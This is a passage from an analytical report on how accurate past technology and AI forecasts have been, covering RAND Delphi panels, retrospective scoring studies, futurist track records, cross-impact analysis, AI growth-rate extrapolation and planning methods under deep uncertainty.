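| Cognitive Systems, 2003 | What can brain science and computing learn from each other? | 352 people | 10–20 years | A few loose expectations | Right on connected devices, wrong on language |
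| European surveys, 2002–2024 | Which information technologies will matter? | 12 to 515 people | Up to about 20 years | Some dates and quantities | Mixed |
| AI researcher surveys, 2016–2024 | When will machines match people? | 352 to 2,778 people | A few years to over a century | Narrow milestones | Too early on games, too late on language and mathematics |
| Expert panels, 2022–2026 | How fast will AI improve, and with what effects? | 169 in the 2022 tournament, 339 experts in LEAP | Months to 2100 | Mainly benchmarks | Progress mostly underestimated |
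| *AI 2027*, 2025 | How might AI overtake people? | A small team | Under 3 years | Quantities for 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| Government scenarios, 2023–2026 | What might AI be like in 2030? | Over 70 experts for the first British set | 4–7 years | Very little | The slowest scenario fits worst |

Different people graded these exercises by different rules, so the last column cannot be used to rank them. Comparing forecasting methods requires a large sample of forecasts that one team has graded by the same rules.

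### Studies that pool many forecasts

The Tauri Group, a consulting firm, built a sample of past technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecast dates were as likely to be too early as too late.

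That study used about 300 forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the firm then enlarged the sample and found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to assess, but it could verify only 1,055. If forecasts that came true are easier to verify than those that didn't, leaving out the unverified half makes the record look better than it was.

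Open Philanthropy later paid the same firm to study forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and verified 435. Fewer than a third of these concerned technology. The rest covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources.

A forecast succeeded if the event happened close enough to the forecast date. The permitted error was 30% of the horizon in either direction, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The table shows the main methods, with the average timing error for events that did happen:

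| Method | Forecasts | Successful | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |

Expert opinion ranks last by a wide margin, but 60 of its 61 forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, so its result is weak evidence about experts in general. The forecasts from quantitative trends came from only three documents, whose success rates ranged from 20% for a United Nations study of agriculture to 68% for a NASA outlook on space. The choice of documents strongly affected the results, perhaps as much as the method did.

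RAND's panels also did badly at predicting *whether* things would happen, which Fye and colleagues found was what experts predicted best. After removing a few outliers, Mullins found that only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true. Those 19 developments happened about six years earlier than forecast on average, so the panels were too cautious about some developments and far too hopeful about those that had not happened.

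With outliers removed, the expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, while an uninformed guess would succeed 21% of the time. Mullins's conclusion that every method beat guessing therefore can't be right for the expert forecasts. The statistical test failed to show that they were worse than guessing, which is not evidence that they were better.

Success rates were similar at all horizons, at 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. Much of this similarity comes from the scoring rule, which lets a thirty-year forecast miss by nine years and still count as a success, but a ten-year forecast by only three. Mullins calculated how often a random date would succeed at each horizon, and averaging those figures within the three groups gives about 12%, 17% and 31%. Ten-year forecasts therefore succeeded nearly three times as often as random dates would have, and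 forecasts of more than twenty years only slightly more often. On this reading, longer-range forecasts are less accurate, as Fye and colleagues found.

The random baseline is also flawed, because it assumes that every event will happen within 59 years. If half the events would never happen, random guesses would succeed only half as often, and even the longest forecasts would look much better than chance. The shortest forecasts would still have the largest advantage, as long as the share of such events was similar at every horizon.

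Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, warned against drawing major conclusions from it in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019). One of his objections is that Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would *first* happen. For example, a 1967 forecast about the labour force in 2000 counts as 32 years wrong because it first came true in 1968. A RAND forecast for 1984 counts as 42 years wrong, apparently because it described a light rocket weapon for soldiers and the bazooka dated from 1942.

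### Why the Japanese rates are not comparable

Japan's realisation rates of 64–84% are based on a looser standard than the 35% in Mullins's sample. They include partly realised topics, and they count topics realised by the time the assessors checked, whatever their forecast dates.

No simple correction can convert the Japanese assessors' rate into Mullins's, because neither way of counting is always more generous. Suppose a panel in 1971 forecast a development for 1981 and it arrived in 1987. The Japanese assessors, who checked the 1971 survey in 1989, would count it as realised, but Mullins would count it as a failure because it came three years after the permitted period ended. If the panel forecast another development for 2000 and it arrived in 1995, Mullins would count it as a success, but the Japanese assessors would have counted it as unrealised in 1989.

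The samples also differ. The Japanese assessors graded whole surveys, sometimes relying on expert opinion, whereas Mullins dropped the 43% of assessable forecasts that the firm had not verified. Even the Japanese rates of full realisation, 10–28%, are not comparable with the 35%, because they do not account for timing.

Mullins's sample includes both the RAND study and the Kahn and Wiener study, so both are judged by the same rule. Of Kahn and Wiener's 32 forecasts, 12 (37.5%) succeeded, compared with about 16% of RAND's. The 37.5% is lower than the 45% that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener, but it covers forecasts about population and labour as well as technology.

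### Whether futurists have a good record

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, defends long-range forecasters against readers who thought their record too poor to justify taking claims about advanced AI seriously. He asked the research firm Arb to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

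Arb searched about a third of the writers' nonfiction and ignored their fiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. The percentages leave out ambiguous cases, and subtracting the technology predictions from the total gives the last column:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | All | Technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
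| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, thought Clarke was fairly solid and found Heinlein unserious.

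Counting the ambiguous cases as misses lowers the three totals to 35%, 40% and 28%. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb assigned each of these the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The results are therefore a better measure of how well these writers predicted what would happen than of how well they predicted when.

Dan Luu graded well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and reached a much harsher verdict. He gave Kurzweil 7% for accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had written too vaguely, or about too distant a future, to be scored. Luu thought the poor predictors applied one or two big ideas to every subject and seldom examined their past mistakes. Accurate predictors, such as the programmer Steve Yegge and the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their own field deeply.

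The explanation is plausible, but Luu's evidence for it is weak. Luu picked the accurate predictors from memory, knowing that they had been right, and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison. Other people with equally deep knowledge may have made confident predictions that failed and were forgotten. Testing the explanation would require choosing the experts before looking at their results.

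Karnofsky and Luu disagree on one factual question, how accurate Kurzweil's predictions were. Karnofsky cites assessments of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Assessors rated roughly half of those for 2009 and a quarter of those for 2019 as true or weakly true, far above Luu's figure of 7%. They used a different list from Luu's and seem to have graded less strictly. Having the same graders assess both lists could settle the disagreement.

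The rest of the disagreement is mostly about standards. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky both accept that about 45% of the innovations Kahn and Wiener predicted came about. Muehlhauser stresses that the two men were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters often were, but he thinks that being right about 40–50% of interesting predictions is a respectable result in itself. Muehlhauser's standard is the better one for judging how far to trust a stated probability. For someone who only wants a list of developments worth preparing for, a hit rate of 45% may be good enough.

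The three writers' accuracy depends on how surprising their predictions were. Arb rated difficulty from 1, for common knowledge, to 5, for a prescient prediction that no existing trend suggested. On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov was right 48% of the time and Clarke 58%, but Heinlein was right on only 1 of 17. The graders knew the outcomes, so they may have rated correct predictions as too easy and failed ones as too difficult, which would make all three writers look worse on difficult predictions than they were.

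Karnofsky argues that forecasts of transformative AI deserve attention even if they are no more accurate than these writers' predictions, and he expects them to be more accurate because people have put far more work into them. A hit rate alone does not support the first claim, because being right about half of many varied predictions does not mean that a particular prediction has a 50% chance of coming true, especially one about an event with hardly any precedent.

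Muehlhauser argues in his article for Open Philanthropy that the evidence is too weak to settle how feasible it is to forecast more than ten years ahead. He looked for a large, varied set of long-range forecasts with precise wording, stated probabilities and a baseline, and found none. He also noticed that nobody connected with the best-known exercises seemed to have checked their forecasts afterwards, which gave the forecasters little reason to try hard. Japan's government, however, has repeatedly had its old surveys assessed.

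The best-designed research, by Philip Tetlock, mostly covers shorter periods. In a forecasting tournament he helped to run, most questions closed within six months. The "long-term" forecasts in his 2005 book usually covered three to five years. Their accuracy declined towards chance, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the way people quote the result. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues reported on forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This suggests that expertise can help over decades on some subjects, but the study's evidence on these two topics does not show whether it helps with technology.

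Muehlhauser seems right that nobody can yet reliably quantify the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Even so, Karnofsky and Luu are not equally well supported on every point. Arb's and Albright's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all such forecasts are worthless, and Luu's results show that a futurist's fame is a poor guide to their accuracy.

### Whether computing was easier to forecast

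Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were far more accurate than their other forecasts. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than those about other technologies, although they found nothing in their data to explain the difference.

The Japanese surveys only partly support the view that forecasts about computing are more accurate than those about other fields, because rival methods often replaced the ones named in their computing topics. The advantage therefore seems fairly firm for forecasts about the growth of computing power and the spread of networks, but weaker for forecasts about the particular products and systems that would use them.

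Forecasters' good record on cheaper chips does not extend to machine intelligence, where RAND's panel was off by decades. Their success with chips is therefore no reason to trust their dates for AI.

### Whether dates for AI changed from too early to too late

Before about 2010, most forecasters who gave dates for AI milestones were too optimistic. RAND's panel on translation, Simon on chess and the Japanese panels on programming by voice each gave dates thirty to forty years too early. Exceptions included Kurzweil on chess and the largest group in the 1972 survey of computer scientists. The pattern is fairly firm for published predictions, though optimists were probably more likely to publish.

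More recent forecasts have often been too pessimistic, most clearly about mathematics contests, which machines mastered much sooner than AI researchers expected in 2016 or superforecasters expected in 2022.

The evidence for this second half of the pattern is much weaker. As with the 2016 milestones, when a development is forecast for a year still to come, the only timing error that can have appeared so far is early arrival, so the errors visible today lean towards pessimism. Some recent forecasts have also been too optimistic, including the 2016 forecasts about folding laundry and *AI 2027*'s forecasts about the pace of events in 2025.

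The type of task may explain the errors better than the year of the forecast. Forecasters have expected capable household robots too soon since 1964, and they still did in 2016. With language, they switched from overestimating progress to underestimating it, probably before 2010. In 2003 the British Cognitive Systems project already underestimated what computing power and text would achieve within its twenty-year horizon.

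### Whether capabilities were easier to forecast than effects

RAND's panels were worse at predicting social effects than capabilities, and the four-day week that Kahn and Wiener forecast never became standard. In Arb's grading, all three science fiction writers did better on what technology would be able to do than on how it would interact with the economy or culture, by 41 percentage points for Asimov, 11 for Clarke and 22 for Heinlein. The groups of predictions are small for Asimov and Heinlein, but the difference has the same direction for all three writers.

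In Mullins's sample, 37% of technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 19% of economic forecasts (17 of 91). Economic forecasts did significantly worse than the rest, but over half of them came from scenarios and none from expert opinion, so method may explain part of the gap.

Population forecasts did best, at 41%, which suggests that society is not always harder to predict than machines. Most of the people who will be adults in twenty years have already been born, so demographers start with much of the information they need. The forecasts that did poorly were about prices, jobs and institutions, which can change direction quickly.

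The evidence for this pattern is moderately strong for older technologies, but the pattern is almost untested for modern AI. Forecasts about AI benchmarks could be checked within months, but most recent forecasts about growth, working hours and employment cannot be checked until 2030 or later.

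## Why transformative change is hard for these methods

No transformative change has happened since organised forecasting began, so nobody can check how well people forecast one, and whether these methods can work on such a change is mostly a matter of argument. Sarma and colleagues note the same problem with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would arrive only once. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

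### Predicting what nobody knows yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history insofar as it depends on new knowledge, which strongly influences it. He reasoned that nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. One of RAND's respondents made much the same argument in 1964.

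Popper seems right about the content of discoveries, but people can sometimes predict what machines will do without knowing how they will do it. In the 1970s nobody knew how factories would make the chips of 2000, yet the trend in chip performance continued. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give chess as another example. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, which correctly showed a program overtaking the world champion in 1997. Chess is the weaker example because programmers already knew that faster machines would play better.

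Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a Delphi study on how to forecast AI. The 12 experts who completed it considered statistical methods more promising than judgement, but still saw a use for both. However, extrapolating a trend requires a measure that can keep registering progress. Unlike chess ratings, exam scores have an upper limit. The best models' scores on the MMLU exam rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, close to the level of human experts. Many later models then scored within a few points of each other, so the results barely distinguished them.

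A smooth trend can also hide a sudden change in usefulness. Suppose a job takes ten steps, and any mistake ruins it. A machine that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the job 11% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90%. Someone who followed only the accuracy of single steps would see steady progress and could miss the point at which the machine became useful to an employer.

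Popper's argument is stronger against forecasts of social effects, because those effects often depend on *how* a machine works. Someone in 1964 could have predicted good machine translation without foreseeing neural networks. But the networks that learned to translate from large amounts of text led to models that also write essays and computer programs. A panel that treated translation as a separate invention had no reason to expect the effects of those models.

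### Missing questions and hidden disagreement

A Delphi panel can estimate dates only for the topics on its list. Gordon and Helmer admitted that their study could not uncover the unexpected. The problem is worse for transformative change, which may depend on several developments that nobody has listed.

One remedy is to ask about outcomes instead of inventions. A question about how many adults will be in the labour force in 2050 covers every invention that might put people out of work, including those no one has imagined. Respondents can allow for surprises by looking at how much such figures have changed in the past. But the answer gives a government little idea what to prepare for, and the past figures include no change as large as a transformative one.

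Summarising answers by their median, as is usual, causes a different problem. Suppose ten experts estimate when AI will be able to do any office job. Five think current methods are enough and answer 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2032. The other five think a completely new approach is needed and answer 2096, 2098, 2100, 2102 and 2104. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 2064, although every answer is more than thirty years from that date. If the expert who answered 2096 switches to 2030, the median falls to between 2031 and 2032, although the other nine answers are unchanged.

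The quartiles (here the third and eighth answers) are 2030 and 2100, so readers can at least see that the panel disagrees, but they can't tell whether it is split into two camps. A panel that answered 2028, 2029, 2030, 2045, 2060, 2068, 2085, 2100, 2102 and 2104 would have the same median and quartiles without being split that way.

Real opinion about AI is divided somewhat like the first panel's, but less sharply. Sarma and colleagues describe one group that thinks current methods need only incremental improvement and expects AGI by the early 2030s. A second group thinks those methods will hit fundamental limits and expects AGI in the 2050s or later, and a third expects it from the mid-2030s to the 2040s. The first view implies urgent spending on safety, while the second implies governing today's narrower AI and funding other lines of research. A policy designed for the median date might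 suit neither view.

Organisers can easily fix this problem by publishing every answer with its reasons, so the objection applies to the summary rather than to asking experts.

### Events that depend on each other

Most surveys ask for a separate date or probability for each topic, although one development can make another much more likely. Gordon and Helmer began working on this problem two years after their RAND study. As Gordon (1994) recounts in *Cross-Impact Method*, they first made a game for an aluminium company. Each card described a future event and its probability. A player rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, the back of the card showed how the probabilities of other events changed. Gordon and Hayward wrote a computer version in 1968, and the method became known as cross-impact analysis.

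A calculation with two events shows why it matters. Suppose a panel gives a 60% chance that AI will match the best AI researchers by 2040 (event *A*), and a 50% chance that robots will do most household chores by then (event *B*). The probabilities must satisfy

P(*B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* if *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*B* if not *A*).

If the panel thinks *A* would raise the chance of *B* to 75%, then 0.5 = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × P(*B* if not *A*), so the chance of *B* without *A* is only 12.5%. The table compares this with the case in which the two events are unrelated:

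| By 2040 | Unrelated events | Linked events |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 30% | 45% |
| Only AI researchers | 30% | 15% |
| Only household robots | 20% | 5% |
| Neither happens | 20% | 35% |

The separate forecasts are 60% and 50% in both columns, but the linked events are much more likely to happen together or not at all. A government that reads only the separate forecasts would underestimate the chance of having to deal with both at once.

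The formula also exposes contradictions. If the panel said that *B* had a 90% chance given *A*, the chance of both would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, which is more than the 50% it gave *B* in total. With these starting figures, the chance of *B* given *A* has to be between 17% and 83%. Gordon thought one of the main benefits of the method was what participants learn from correcting such contradictions.

With more events, a computer program picks one at random, uses a random number to determine whether it happens, and adjusts the odds of the others. In the example, *A* raises the odds of *B* from 1:1 to 3:1, so if *A* happens, the program multiplies the odds of *B* by three. It does this for every event, then repeats the whole process many times and counts how often each event occurred. Analysts can then change one probability, for instance to represent a research programme, and run the simulation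 again.

The number of judgements grows quickly with the number of events. Ten events require 90 conditional probabilities and forty require 1,560, and Gordon warned that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". The 836 topics in Japan's latest survey would require almost 700,000. Gordon also conceded that nobody had proved conditional judgements more accurate than ordinary ones, and that the method considers only pairs of events, although three or more may interact.

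Cross-impact analysis can also confuse correlation with cause. In the example, learning that household robots exist raises the probability of AI researchers from 60% to 90% (0.45/0.50). This doesn't mean that subsidising household robots would speed up AI research, since the robots may be a result of it. Helmer (1977), in *Problems in futures research*, presented a causal version meant to avoid the criticisms of the correlational one. But a causal version needs experts to know what causes what, and they often disagree about that. The method is therefore more useful for checking whether a set of forecasts is consistent than for producing new ones.

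### Small errors in a growth rate

METR's time horizons for AI have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. Over five years, the slower rate would multiply them by about 380 and the faster rate by about 33,000. If AI starts with tasks that take a person 12 hours, it would reach tasks that take a little over two working years at the slower rate and nearly two hundred at the faster one.

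Forecasters face much less uncertainty when they estimate the date AI will reach a fixed level than when they estimate its level in a given year. Growth of 380-fold takes five years at the slower rate and a little under three at the faster one. But forecasters need to know which level matters. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be close to general intelligence or far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

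The rate itself may change if AI speeds up its own development. Sarma and colleagues describe three views of this:

- **Gradual:** AI speeds up research slightly, then more, so outsiders have years in which to notice and respond.
- **Rapid:** once AI does most of the research, companies make years of progress in months, possibly before they release anything.
- **Bottleneck:** shortages of hardware, data or new ideas keep progress slow even if AI does all the research.

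Measuring how much research AI has automated may not be enough to predict how fast research will go. In a simple model, AI does a share *f* of the research instantly and the rest takes as long as before, so research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Raising *f* from 50% to 55% increases the speed only from 2 to 2.2 times, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles it from 10 to 20 times. A small error in measuring the share therefore matters most when automation is nearly complete. The model also leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments to run, which more AI researchers cannot shorten unless they also get more computing power or need fewer experiments.

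By early 2026 there was some evidence that the feedback had begun. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and called it the company's first model to be "instrumental in creating itself". The same month, Anthropic reported large productivity gains from AI in programming and machine learning research. According to Sarma and colleagues, people still directed research strategy and came up with the new hypotheses.

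Most of this evidence came from the companies themselves, which have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution and kept their most detailed productivity data private. Workers' impressions can also be badly wrong. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Sarma and colleagues add that AI might have to do more of the research just to keep progress at its present pace. These reports make acceleration more believable, but they give no usable estimate of its rate.

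### Breaks in the trend

A ban on large training runs or a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips could stop progress in AI, and a new method could speed it up. If the chance of such an event is 3% each year, the chance of at least one in 25 years is 1 − 0.97^25, or about 53%. At 1% a year, it is about 22%. Nobody knows the real figure, but even a small yearly chance becomes important over the periods these exercises cover.

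AI research has had several "winters", in which funding and progress declined. Sarma and colleagues think another is plausible, for example because of tighter credit or public opposition. They also cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public text for training between 2026 and 2032, although synthetic data may replace it.

Many forecasts, including Japan's eleventh survey, leave out breaks. Sarma and colleagues also largely assume that investment and progress will continue. Suppose a panel gives a development an 80% chance of happening within 25 years if no break occurs, and the chance of a break in that period is 53%. The overall probability could then range from about 37%, if every break prevents the development, to 91%, if every break brings it about.

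Trends often survive upheavals. American output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, despite two world wars and the Great Depression, which is a good reason not to expect every crisis to stop technical progress. But transformative change would itself break the economic trend. Economists who extend the growth figures therefore assume that it won't happen, while people who extend AI capabilities far enough will eventually predict that it will, and neither set of past data shows which trend will break.

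### Forecasts that influence events

A forecast about AI, unlike one about an eclipse, may affect what it predicts, because it may change how much people invest in AI. Gordon Moore said in 1996 that Moore's law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The American semiconductor industry's 1994 roadmap used the law as its baseline, which helped firms, investors and government plan together.

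Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts about AI can speed up development by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones can reduce investment or make people complacent. One of RAND's panellists pointed out in 1964 that a warning might also prevent what it describes. Sarma and colleagues see a benefit in this influence, because shared expectations can help people coordinate safety research and prepare laws, much as Moore's law helped chip makers.

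That is a fair defence of publishing forecasts, but it also makes them harder to use as evidence. Sarma and colleagues rate both rising investment and the shift towards earlier dates as robust signals. If early dates attract investors, and their investment then leads forecasters to choose even earlier dates, the two signals are partly the same. Forecasters and people in AI companies also often know each other, so they may share mistakes.

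A forecast can be self-fulfilling only if people are able and willing to carry it out, and the US Department of Energy's robotics roadmap lacked such people. Forecasters can reduce the circularity by stating what they assume about investment and regulation, although conditional forecasts are harder to score.

### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected to arguments about remote technologies that begin with something that might become possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now. By the end, the speaker is treating the possibility as a fact. One example is the argument that if machines come to act more independently, we must change criminal law to hold them responsible. In the most extreme case, the argument is that because science could end ageing, anyone who questions the research is complicit in murder.

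Nordmann contrasted these arguments with a warning that the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades if global warming continues. The warning leads people to ask whether warming will continue and what they can do about it, which are questions about the present. The arguments he criticised skip such questions. He added that ethical concern is scarce, so devoting it to incredible futures leaves less for technologies that are already changing people's lives.

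The objection applies to some uses of AI foresight. A ministry makes the mistake Nordmann described if it quotes economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress without saying that they gave that scenario a 14% chance. But his examples also show how hard it is to tell which futures are incredible. In 2007 he also listed direct links between brains and machines, which are still rare. Machines that act for people, however, are now products, and courts may have to decide who is liable for what these machines do, even if punishing the machines themselves is still a remote idea.

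Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, accepts much of this criticism but thinks Nordmann views anticipation too narrowly, as preparation based on knowledge of what may come. Urueña distinguishes four approaches, which aim to predict the future, plan for it strategically, explore alternatives, or critically examine the visions people already hold. The last can serve Nordmann's own purpose, because participants ask how plausible and desirable a promised future is before anyone acts on it.

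Urueña also points to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change how it develops but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, it is much harder to change. Waiting for firm evidence, as Nordmann would often prefer, may therefore mean waiting too long.

Another reply is that likelihood alone should not decide what deserves attention. A 5% chance of losing £1,000 billion is an expected loss of £50 billion, more than a certain loss of £20 billion. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for attacks they consider unlikely. But nobody can measure that 5% probability. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that people can use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any spending, and that hasty regulation may protect large companies from smaller rivals.

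Nordmann's criticism is a good reason to keep every conclusion explicitly conditional, but it does little to justify ignoring remote possibilities. It remains unclear how many resources should go to studying them.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

With an ordinary risk, such as a house fire, an insurer can estimate the chance from past cases. Under deep uncertainty, experts have no such agreed estimate. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend a method called robust decision making for such situations. (This is Steven Popper of RAND, not the philosopher.)

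The method has roots in a dispute at RAND about computer simulations of war. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982 and a British fleet set out to retake them, sceptics challenged colleagues who favoured the simulations to predict the outcome. They refused, saying that the models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics asked what such insight was worth. Robust decision making offers an answer, which is that a model too poor for prediction may still show what would make a plan fail. It works as follows:

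1. Officials and other people affected agree on their goals, the possible actions, the main uncertainties and one or more models that link them.
2. Analysts run each plan through many combinations of assumptions, without choosing a most likely one.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate success from failure, and describe these conditions as scenarios.
4. They compare how much each plan would lose, relative to the alternatives, in different futures.
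5. Officials improve the plans, often by adding signs to watch for and actions to take if those signs appear. The analysts then test the new plans.

Suppose a government is preparing for job losses from AI. It can wait, start a large retraining programme now, or set up a small one that it can expand if jobs begin to disappear. The table gives invented total costs, in billions of pounds, including the harm to workers:

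| Plan | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Large programme now | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Small, expandable programme | 5 | 18 | 55 | 15 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's cost and the cost of the best plan for that future. For example, if progress is rapid, waiting costs 60 more than the large programme, so its regret is 60. The small programme is best in only one of the three futures, but its largest regret is smaller than any other plan's, so it is the most robust by this standard.

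Officials can then ask which probabilities would change the choice. If slow and rapid progress are the only two possibilities, the small programme has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of rapid progress is between 10% and about 62%. Someone who puts that chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 50% can therefore support the same plan without first agreeing on a forecast.

But the method still depends on judgement. People choose which futures to test, so they can leave out the decisive one, just as a Delphi panel can. They also choose what counts as robust. Someone who is sure that rapid progress has less than a 10% chance could reasonably object to paying for the small programme.

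The models are another weakness. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, recommends the method for climate policy, where he thinks the search for predictions can do harm. Climate planners can at least use physical models of temperature and rainfall, but no comparable model links AI capabilities to employment or political power. Analysts can test several rival models, but if all of them omit the same effect, running them thousands of times will not reveal it.

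Adaptive plans also need time. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can generally wait for observed job losses before activating economic measures, but should prepare them in advance, because new unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years to legislate and set up. Under the rapid view of AI progress, companies might automate much of their research before outsiders noticed. If the small programme in the example could not expand in time, its cost under rapid progress might be 95 instead of 55. Its largest regret would then be 55, and the large programme would be the more robust choice.
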